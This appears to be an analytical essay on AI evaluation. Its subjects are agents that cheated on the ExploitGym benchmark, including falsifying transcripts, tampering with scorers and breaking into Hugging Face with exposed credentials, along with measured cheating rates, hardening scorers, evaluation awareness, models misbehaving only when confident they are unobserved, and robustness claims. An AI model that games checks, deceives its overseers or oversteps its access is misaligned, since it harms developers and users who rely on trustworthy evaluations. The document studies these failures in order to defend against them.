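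Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking their targets. Submitting such a flag would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to deceive a transcript reviewer, although OpenAI had not set one up.

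Hundreds of them worked on replacing the targets with easier ones, altering the transcripts, and tampering with the grading. None of these approaches had produced a general way past the scorer by July 13. But working as a group gave the agents information that no single agent could get. An agent's run ends when it submits, so it normally learns nothing about how the scorer works. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks so that the others could observe how the scorer behaved. An evaluator who counted each agent's iteration budget separately would have badly underestimated the group's budget.

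The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. Agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR considers this a more important motive than finding solutions, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had none. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the attack dominated the message board. About 700 agents took part. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but thought it would help their peers. Early on July 12 a large share of the runs stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

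Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials of the technique, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR received transcripts only from agents with some link to the message board or the intrusion, so the 7% does not apply to all the agents OpenAI ran. The true share could be higher even in these transcripts, because successful falsification might leave no trace.

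The investigation also covered only June 26 to July 13, although agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. METR did not examine how training had produced this behavior or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that the report marks every important redaction.

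The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These analyst agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the analyst agents had lied. The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents intended.

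The agents' false belief probably kept them from submitting the flags they had computed. Submitting them would have inflated the benchmark's results without anyone noticing. But the belief also gave the agents a reason to falsify transcripts and to look for information outside OpenAI. So an evaluator who announces a check gives agents something to try to get around, even if the check does not exist.

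### How often current models cheat

Newer models appear to cheat much less. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

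The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between them and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The order near the top is uncertain, though, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or constantly in one. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

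The same models cheated more often in other tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that this was a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognizing that it is being tested. Peralice calls these results, which come from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

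Studies of slightly older models also disagree about how often models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates on AISI's cybersecurity tasks from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the success rate without cheating was 26.1%.

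Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's study, which listed prohibited behaviors and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still got some passes by cheating, and four cheated more under such instructions. The agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing infrastructure. ExploitGym's instructions had likewise warned agents that any approach other than exploiting the named vulnerability would fail.

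A model's cheating rate depends on the tasks, instructions and opportunities to cheat that it is given. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), but the model could still cheat under other conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how researchers detect it. Asking the model is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Human and AI reviewers also make mistakes. Peralice at first mistook correct detections of cheating by Fable 5.2 for grader errors, because the model had misdescribed its solutions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a reviewer by planting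 shortcuts in the tasks that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them. The resulting count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but misses any others the agent finds.

### Making the scoring harder to attack

On six of the ten benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, poor isolation or misplaced trust in the agent's output made the main exploit possible. An evaluator can remove much of this risk by stopping the agent, copying out its work and scoring the copy on a clean machine that the agent could never change. But the copied work can still contain an attack, which can take effect if the scorer executes the work or a language model reads it as instructions. This separation also does not fix a badly written scoring rule.

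Evaluators also need to separate agents from one another, including in any service the agents share. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, but agents were communicating again two days later because the new store also allowed it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how contact between agents affects cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A low cheating rate among agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents cheat when they can see each other's work. Evaluators can't fully isolate agents when testing how they work together.

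Checking that every task is solvable removes one reason to cheat and makes the scores more meaningful. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, an agent can score above 65% only by cheating. The simplest check is to run a known solution through the scorer. But nobody may have a solution to the hardest tasks, which matter most when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities, and METR notes that it is not always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited. An agent may also cheat on a solvable task because cheating is easier. Including a few tasks known to be impossible can help evaluators catch cheating, since a pass on one of them means that either the agent cheated or the scorer is broken.

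Before using a scorer, evaluators should test it with an agent that does nothing and with one that only tries to cheat. Both should score zero. Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for this purpose, and BenchJack automates much of the work. As with any adaptive attack, a clean audit is less informative when the auditor is weak, and a model under test may be better at finding flaws than the auditor was. Evaluators also have to repeat the audit whenever the testing software changes.

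Finally, evaluators need records that the agent cannot reach. A transcript is weak evidence if it passes through software that the agent can alter. A separate system can log network traffic and the commands that ran, and investigators can compare those logs with the transcript. Logs kept on another machine are still at risk if the agents can break into it. By July 13, agents had gained administrator access to the store that held their messages, and METR could not completely rule out that they had edited some of them. Someone also has to read the records. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyze its 1,300 transcripts and still had to rely on AI analysts it did not fully trust.

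## What a test can say about behavior after it ends

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a defeat device, software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. It used cues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, so more of them would not have exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University came across it because they measured exhaust on the road.

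Safety evaluations have the same weakness. Secret items, adaptive attacks and a well-protected scorer make measurements of the tested behavior more trustworthy, but people use the results to predict what the system will do after the test.

### An inspector with one inspection

Inspection games show what an inspector can achieve against someone who may cheat when it is impossible to check everything. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed these games in 2002.

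Suppose a factory can dump waste once, on either of two days, and an inspector can visit on only one of them. The factory gains 1 if it dumps unseen and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. After the first day, both sides know whether the inspector has visited. An inspector who always comes on the first day achieves nothing, because the factory can dump on the second day and gain 1.

The inspector's best strategy is to visit on the first day with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. If the factory dumps on the first day, it gets away with it two times in three, for an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, it can dump safely only when the inspector has already visited, so its average gain is also 1/3. This strategy cuts the factory's gain by two thirds without any extra visits.

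Certifying a system once, before release, is like always visiting on the first day.

### Harm after certification

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm such a certificate allows. The adversary need not be the AI system itself. It can be an outsider who tampers with what the system reads, such as the responses of its tools. The theorem, published in October 2026, has five premises:

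1. Until certification, the adversary can make the system behave exactly like one with no adversary. Matching the average failure rate is not enough, because every pattern the evaluator can observe must be equally likely in both cases.
2. The adversary learns of the certification before its next move.
3. The certification is final, and nobody acts on later results.
4. The adversary keeps its access and can then make each use fail with probability *v*.
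5. The evaluator certifies a system with no adversary with a probability of at least 1 − *γ*. Without this premise, an evaluator could prevent all harm by never certifying anything.

The proof imagines the same evaluation of two systems, one with no adversary and one with an adversary that stays dormant, using the same random draws for both. The evaluator observes the same results and so makes the same decision at the same moment. The adversary therefore gets its certificate with a probability of at least 1 − *γ*. In each of the *H* uses that follow, the system fails with probability *v* instead of *p*, the rate without an adversary. The expected number of extra failures is at least

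H(v − p)(1 − γ)

With 1,000 later uses, *v* = 0.5, *p* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.05, this comes to 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95, or at least 465 extra failures.

The evaluator cannot lower this bound by changing the test. Singh calculates that ruling out a rise of one percentage point above a 45% failure rate would take about 22,942 trials on average. Running that many trials would support a far more precise claim about behavior during the test, but it would not change the bound. Choosing the trials at random or adapting them to earlier results doesn't lower it either, and postponing the certificate lowers it only if fewer uses follow.

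Any given test result is equally likely whether or not a dormant adversary is present, so a pass does not change the odds that one is. The theorem covers the worst case and does not give the probability of such an adversary.

### Robots and bank accounts

Singh tried the strategy in simulations where language models directed several robots. The adversary suppressed collision warnings. A violation meant that the planned distance between robots fell to or below a set threshold, not that they touched. Certification required only three clean episodes because the rule was designed to exclude a failure rate of 88%, not to serve as a realistic safety standard. Violations then occurred in 34 of the 36 remaining episodes (94%), compared with a reference rate of 22.5%.

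A similar run on a second robot task produced a much weaker result. Violations occurred in 14 of 31 episodes after certification, or 45%, the same as the reference rate for that task, so the attack may have had no effect there.

The experiment with tool-using agents is better evidence because it has a direct control. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini handled simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo, and the adversary could plant instructions in the data the agent's tools returned. All 48 test histories led to certification. Singh then continued each history for four more tasks with the attack and, separately, for four more without it. The attack caused 96 violations in 192 tasks. Without it, 191 tasks had no violations and one timed out. If the timeout counts as a violation, the attack added an average of 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

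Hiding the moment of certification reduces the harm but does not prevent it. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only an unreliable hint before each task. The hint read "review" 80% of the time during assessment and 20% afterward. On average, the model put the probability that certification was over at 7% during assessment and 74% afterward. It caused 2.07 violations per run of eight tasks after certification, compared with 1.41 when the hints were coin flips. At the 50% rate in the earlier experiment, an attacker who knew the exact moment would have caused about four. Some tasks had no clear outcome, however, and under the least favorable assumptions about them, the difference between informative and random hints could be zero.

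### Monitoring with the power to stop

The bound no longer applies if someone keeps monitoring the system and can withdraw the certificate. Singh proposes a monitor that compares the failures so far with a reference rate and permanently stops the system when they become too improbable under that rate. If the system's true failure rate is at or below the reference rate, the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most *α*.

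Without monitoring, the worst-case number of extra failures grows in proportion to the number of uses, but with monitoring it grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. For a reference rate of 1% and an *α* of 5%, Singh's formula limits the extra failures over 1,000 uses to about 133, compared with at least 465 in the earlier example. Over 10,000 uses, the figures are about 431 and 4,655.

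In a live test on the banking tasks, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. It stopped 45 of the 48 attacked deployments and none of the 48 without an attack.

Much of this reduction came from the monitored agents carrying out fewer tasks, 12.21 on average instead of 24. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, the shorter runs alone would have brought violations down to about 6.1. The remaining drop to 3.81 came from the attacker committing fewer violations per task.

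The monitor needs reliable reports of what happened and can act only after failures occur. It suits harms people can tolerate a few times, such as small unauthorized payments. A system that could cause a catastrophe in a single use needs other protection.

### When the model itself is the adversary

An AI model that passed its tests in order to misbehave later would keep its access after release, since it is the system in use. It usually isn't told that it has been certified, so it would have to infer from its surroundings whether it was being tested or used. Certification is only partly final, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has published.

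Researchers often measure separately whether a model detects a test, mentions it, and acts on it. How closely real models fit the other premises depends on all three. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns against treating them as one, and Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Across their experiments on 37 open models, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant.

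### Detecting a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), published in September 2026 by the research program LASR Labs and AISI, measures how well models can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Twelve models read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve.

The benchmark's score is an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. All of these models are older than the current leading models.

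A cautious model could exploit an AUROC of 0.89 without classifying every conversation correctly. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it was confident that the situation was real. Suppose the model rates how real each conversation seems, and its ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. If it misbehaved only in the 5% of real conversations that seemed most genuine, it would misbehave in about one test in 2,800 at an AUROC of 0.89, and about one in 240 at 0.76.

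This calculation assumes that a model can judge its situation as well during a task as when asked afterward, which nobody has established. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, if the models answer honestly. They also found that the source of the real conversations affects the result. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more natural than those with other models, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores.

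Some apparent awareness of being tested is only sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which exam-like formatting appeared equally in test and real-use contexts. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, which is close to guessing. The distinction matters less to an evaluator whose tests look like exams, because a model could use the format as a cue, just as Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel.

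*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) shows which cues are hard to remove. The researchers tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. A second model played the users and supplied the tool results. To make the setting realistic, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

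They then compared simulated coding sessions with their own staff's real use of Claude Code. When the tasks were ordinary, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models could still recognize the sabotage tests, often because those tasks were unusually sensitive. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that a plausible task matters more than a realistic scenario.

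Better simulation cannot fully solve this problem, because few real users ask a model to reduce its successor's instinct for self-preservation. If such requests become common, though, a model should find them as suspicious in real use as in the test, so its behavior in the test would predict its behavior in real use.

The case study found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a subset judged them all to be false alarms. Two of the models often refused to do the safety research, so they had fewer chances to sabotage it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, which is the strategy the bell-curve calculation describes.

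### Mentioning the test

The easiest way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to search its written reasoning for remarks about it. In the AISI case study, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read that model's reasoning.

A model that mentions being tested less often may be noticing fewer tests, or it may have stopped mentioning the ones it notices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a later AISI comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, while correct detection when AISI asked afterward rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model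 was less aware of being tested.

Training may have contributed to such silence in later models. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic accidentally let its scoring of Mythos and Opus 4.7 depend on their written reasoning in about 7.8% of training episodes. This could have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. When Anthropic analyzed Mythos's internal activity during audits, it found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of turns. In most of those turns, the model didn't mention it.

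Reading a model's internal activity might get around this, but current methods are unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then used the sign as a label to evaluate three families of methods that read internal activity. The methods were given no information about what the sign meant, and none could reliably predict when it would appear.

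The trained model mostly reacted to exam questions. Without special instructions, it added the sign to 91% of answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz, and to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The experiment is therefore about recognizing obvious tests, which should have made the methods' task easier.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar disconnect in six open models. A simple classifier could distinguish tests from real conversations using the models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. But the classifier's score for a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation of at most 0.19.

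### Acting on it

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. Researchers check whether it does by changing what the model believes about its situation and comparing its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, describes one such experiment. Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that part of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test, although weakening these features could also have had other effects.

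Nayan and colleagues changed only the wording around harmful requests. Averaged over 35 open models, compliance was 18.0% with the original wording. It fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Better behavior for graders would not by itself explain the second drop. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

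A model's behavior also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the prompt was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the prompt was testing its limits. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a safety score too low as well as too high. Donnelly and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed open models' answers.

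Some models act differently when they recognize a test, but the evidence does not show that any model can imitate a safe one exactly until release, as Singh's theorem requires. Even without exact imitation or any plan, a model whose behavior changes with the setting can produce misleading scores.

### Simulating deployment

If recognizable tests are the problem, evaluators can use material from real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI published in July, did this as follows:

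1. They sampled real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders running on GPT-5 estimated the rates of known kinds.
4. After release, the same graders measured the rates in real use, so the researchers could check their predictions.

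The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. To measure awareness, the researchers compared simulated conversations with real use and with traditional tests, using GPT-5.2 for all three. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, which gives the upper limits in the table.

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
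|---|---|---|---|
| A separate detector classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | at most 14% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | at most 0.05% | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how somebody is overseeing it | 0.12% | at most 0.3% | 0.84–76% |

The predictions were useful but uneven. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others.

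Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The simulation did better than the difficult prompts, but overall it was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These larger changes are the ones a company most needs to know about before a release.

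The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the service perfectly, its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

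Tools make such a match difficult. An agent may read files, change them and send messages, and an evaluator cannot let an untested model do this on live systems. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of similar tool calls. A judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

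Li and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method and found that the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how real the conversation looked, even after they replaced the last nine messages. A new model might notice that the earlier replies attributed to it do not sound like its own.

Rare failures are a harder limit, because a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate. That works only if the old conversations contain situations that trigger the failure. They cannot contain requests for abilities that no earlier model had, and they would not reveal a model that waits to misbehave until it sees a sign of its release, such as a news report. Simulated deployment therefore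 works best for common misbehavior and worst for the high-stakes situations in which the AISI tests were easiest to recognize.

Outsiders also lack access to recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation was still right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

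### Scheming or playing along

Researchers often interpret differences between monitored and unmonitored behavior as scheming, in which a model hides a lasting goal of its own. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that some models may instead recognize a safety experiment and produce the dramatic misbehavior they expect the researchers to find interesting.

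Baek and colleagues told several models that they were serving real users, but the models still classified between 15% and 55% of the conversations as tests. The researchers argue that a schemer should behave well when it suspects a test, yet models misbehave in such experiments. When they trained four models to be more sycophantic, meaning more eager to agree with the user, three became significantly better at noticing cues that they were being tested, with little increase in misbehavior.

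They also examined the internal features of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, while it processed examples of misbehavior under monitored and unmonitored conditions. Features related to ratings differed most between the two conditions. Features related to getting caught were more active overall but differed less.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 5.1-percentage-point difference for the rating features is not much larger than the uncertainty in the underlying figures. One passage that activated these features expressed worry that a bad rating could lead to changes in future versions of the model. A schemer protecting its goals would have the same worry. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might also misbehave despite suspecting a test, and that their results do not rule out scheming.

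The two explanations make different predictions, which experiments could test.

| What the experimenter changes or examines | If the model is scheming | If the model is playing along |
|---|---|---|
| The model becomes more confident that this is a test | It misbehaves less | It misbehaves more if the scenario seems to invite it |
| The researcher seems to hope for good behavior | Little change | It misbehaves less |
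| Ordinary work with nothing that suggests safety research | It misbehaves when it expects to escape notice | It rarely misbehaves |
| Many unrelated tasks | The same hidden goal keeps appearing | The apparent goal changes with the story |

The most informative experiment would vary the model's belief about being tested separately from what the researcher seems to want, because most existing scenarios change both together. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 counts against playing along as a general explanation, since weakening the model's recognition of tests made it misbehave more. But this does not establish scheming, because a model that had merely learned to be careful around examiners would react the same way.

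If a model misbehaves in a test because it is playing along, the result exaggerates the danger in ordinary use. A clean result understates the danger if the model is scheming.

### Testing after release

Singh's theorem and the experiments on awareness are both reasons to continue testing after release. Singh notes that the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market.

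Random audits of real use can catch violations after a test ends. Suppose an evaluator examines a random 1% of real sessions, the model can't tell which ones, and the company withdraws the model at the first confirmed violation. On average, the model will have committed 100 violations by the time an audit catches one. Misbehaving less often would delay the discovery but not change that average. Auditing 10% of sessions would reduce it to ten.

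These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every violation and a safe model never commits one. If safe models occasionally fail, the company needs a rule that allows a few failures, such as Singh's monitor. Auditors also have to read real users' conversations, which raises privacy problems that a laboratory test avoids.

Audits examine what has already happened, so they do not need to look realistic. If a model behaves differently in real use, the sessions the auditor reads will include that behavior, provided that the model cannot tamper with the records. Comparing predicted and actual rates, as Williams and colleagues do, also shows with each release how far the company's earlier predictions deserve trust.

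Testing after release cannot undo harm, so it does not replace testing beforehand where one failure would be intolerable. In those cases, a company can limit what the system can do at first, for example by withholding access to payments or laboratory equipment, and extend its access as it gathers evidence from real use. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer limit access this way or withdraw the model after a failed audit.

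## What a robustness claim should state

A company deciding how much access to give a new system needs to know what its test results cover. A robustness claim is a statement that a system keeps a safety property against a specified optimizer with a specified budget. Published results often omit part of this specification, so results for the same model can seem to contradict each other. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resisted hidden instructions in 99.79% of queries in its own automated test. In a Gray Swan test in the same card, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts. Both figures can be right because the tests used different attacks and measured success per query in one case and per scenario in the other.

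### Five ways to resist 99% of attacks

Suppose a company announces that its model resisted 99% of attacks. Each row of the table describes a hypothetical test that would make this claim true.

| Test | Result behind the 99% | What the announcement hides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 published attack prompts, one attempt each | 10 prompts worked | The developer had trained the model on most of these prompts |
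| 100 cases, 100 attempts at each | 100 attempts worked, one in every case | A persistent attacker broke every case |
| 100 cases, up to 100 attempts at each | One case broke | A persistent attacker usually failed |
| 1,000 new attack prompts, one attempt each | 10 prompts worked | The model also refused 400 of 1,000 harmless requests |
| 1,000 new attack prompts, one attempt each | The scorer recorded 10 successes | The scorer notices one success in five, so about 50 prompts worked |

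The two tests with 100 cases involve almost the same number of attempts but lead to opposite conclusions about a persistent attacker, and a reader cannot tell them apart from the percentage alone.

### The property and the system

A robustness claim has to define failure, or readers will mistake a narrow test for a broad one. Alpay and Alpay planted marker strings in the documents and tool results that an agent reads, and counted a failure whenever the agent repeated a forbidden marker or named a forbidden action. Under this definition, nobody has to judge whether the output is harmful, but an agent that leaked a secret in different words would pass. Alpay and Alpay therefore treat a recorded violation as proof of insecurity, but not a clean result as proof of security.

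The claim also has to identify the exact system, including its safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same weights but different safeguards. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while the versions with full production safeguards always refused. Similarly, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. A misuse result for Fable therefore does not apply to Mythos.

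Smaller differences matter too. In OpenAI's tests of workplace agents, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0% without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, and 7.4% with one. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more often for users flagged as high-risk, so the result can depend on the tester's account. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organized, all teams used the same open model, but the attack success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the software the defending team had built around it.

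### The attacker and the effort

A robustness claim should state the attacker's goal, because obtaining one particular secret is harder than obtaining any harmful output at all. It should also state the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see its replies and the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only its replies. A defense that holds against attackers who see only replies may fail once someone publishes the weights. The stated limits on the attacker also determine which breaks count against the claim. For example, Alpay and Alpay's attacker can write documents and tool results but cannot edit the system prompt, the defense or the scorer.

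If the optimizer is the model itself, the claim should include evidence about whether the model recognized the test and what it did as a result. Anthropic reported that signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

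The claim has to state the whole iteration budget, not only the number of attempts, and whether that budget applies to each case or to the whole test. It also has to describe the search methods, because a faulty attack makes a weak system look strong. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling invisible whitespace tokens can reduce the success rate of GCG, a standard automated attack, by 28%. Such an error causes no crash or warning, so the claim should also include the same attack's success rate against a system known to be weak.

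A robustness claim should also state the stopping rule, so that readers don't overestimate what a pass shows. In Singh's robot simulations, an evaluator certifies a system once the evidence against an 88% failure rate is strong enough, compared with a reference rate of 22.5%. If testing can continue without limit, Singh's formula implies that even a system that fails about 57% of the time will almost certainly be certified eventually. The certificate would be valid, since it only rules out a failure rate of 88% or more during the test. But a reader who knew only that the system had passed would probably assume a much lower failure rate.

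### The scorer and the cases

A robustness claim should state how the testers checked the scorer. Nasr and colleagues examined all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. This check removes false successes but cannot find real successes that the scorer marked as failures. To find those, testers have to read a sample of the apparent failures.

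A robustness claim should also state how crashed runs were counted. In the competition, Jain and colleagues excluded 838 of 18,422 battles because the defender's software had failed. Attackers won 19.6% of the rest. The overall rate would have been 18.7% if attackers had won none of the excluded battles, and 23.2% if they had won all of them. The range would be wider if attacks could cause crashes and the testers excluded those runs too.

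The claim also has to list the kinds of cases, because an average can hide opposite weaknesses. In a follow-up experiment, Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack three defenders 60 times each in several scenarios. The table shows how often the attacker won in two of those scenarios.

| Defender | Revealing an earlier user's password | Accepting a forged change to a reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|
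| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

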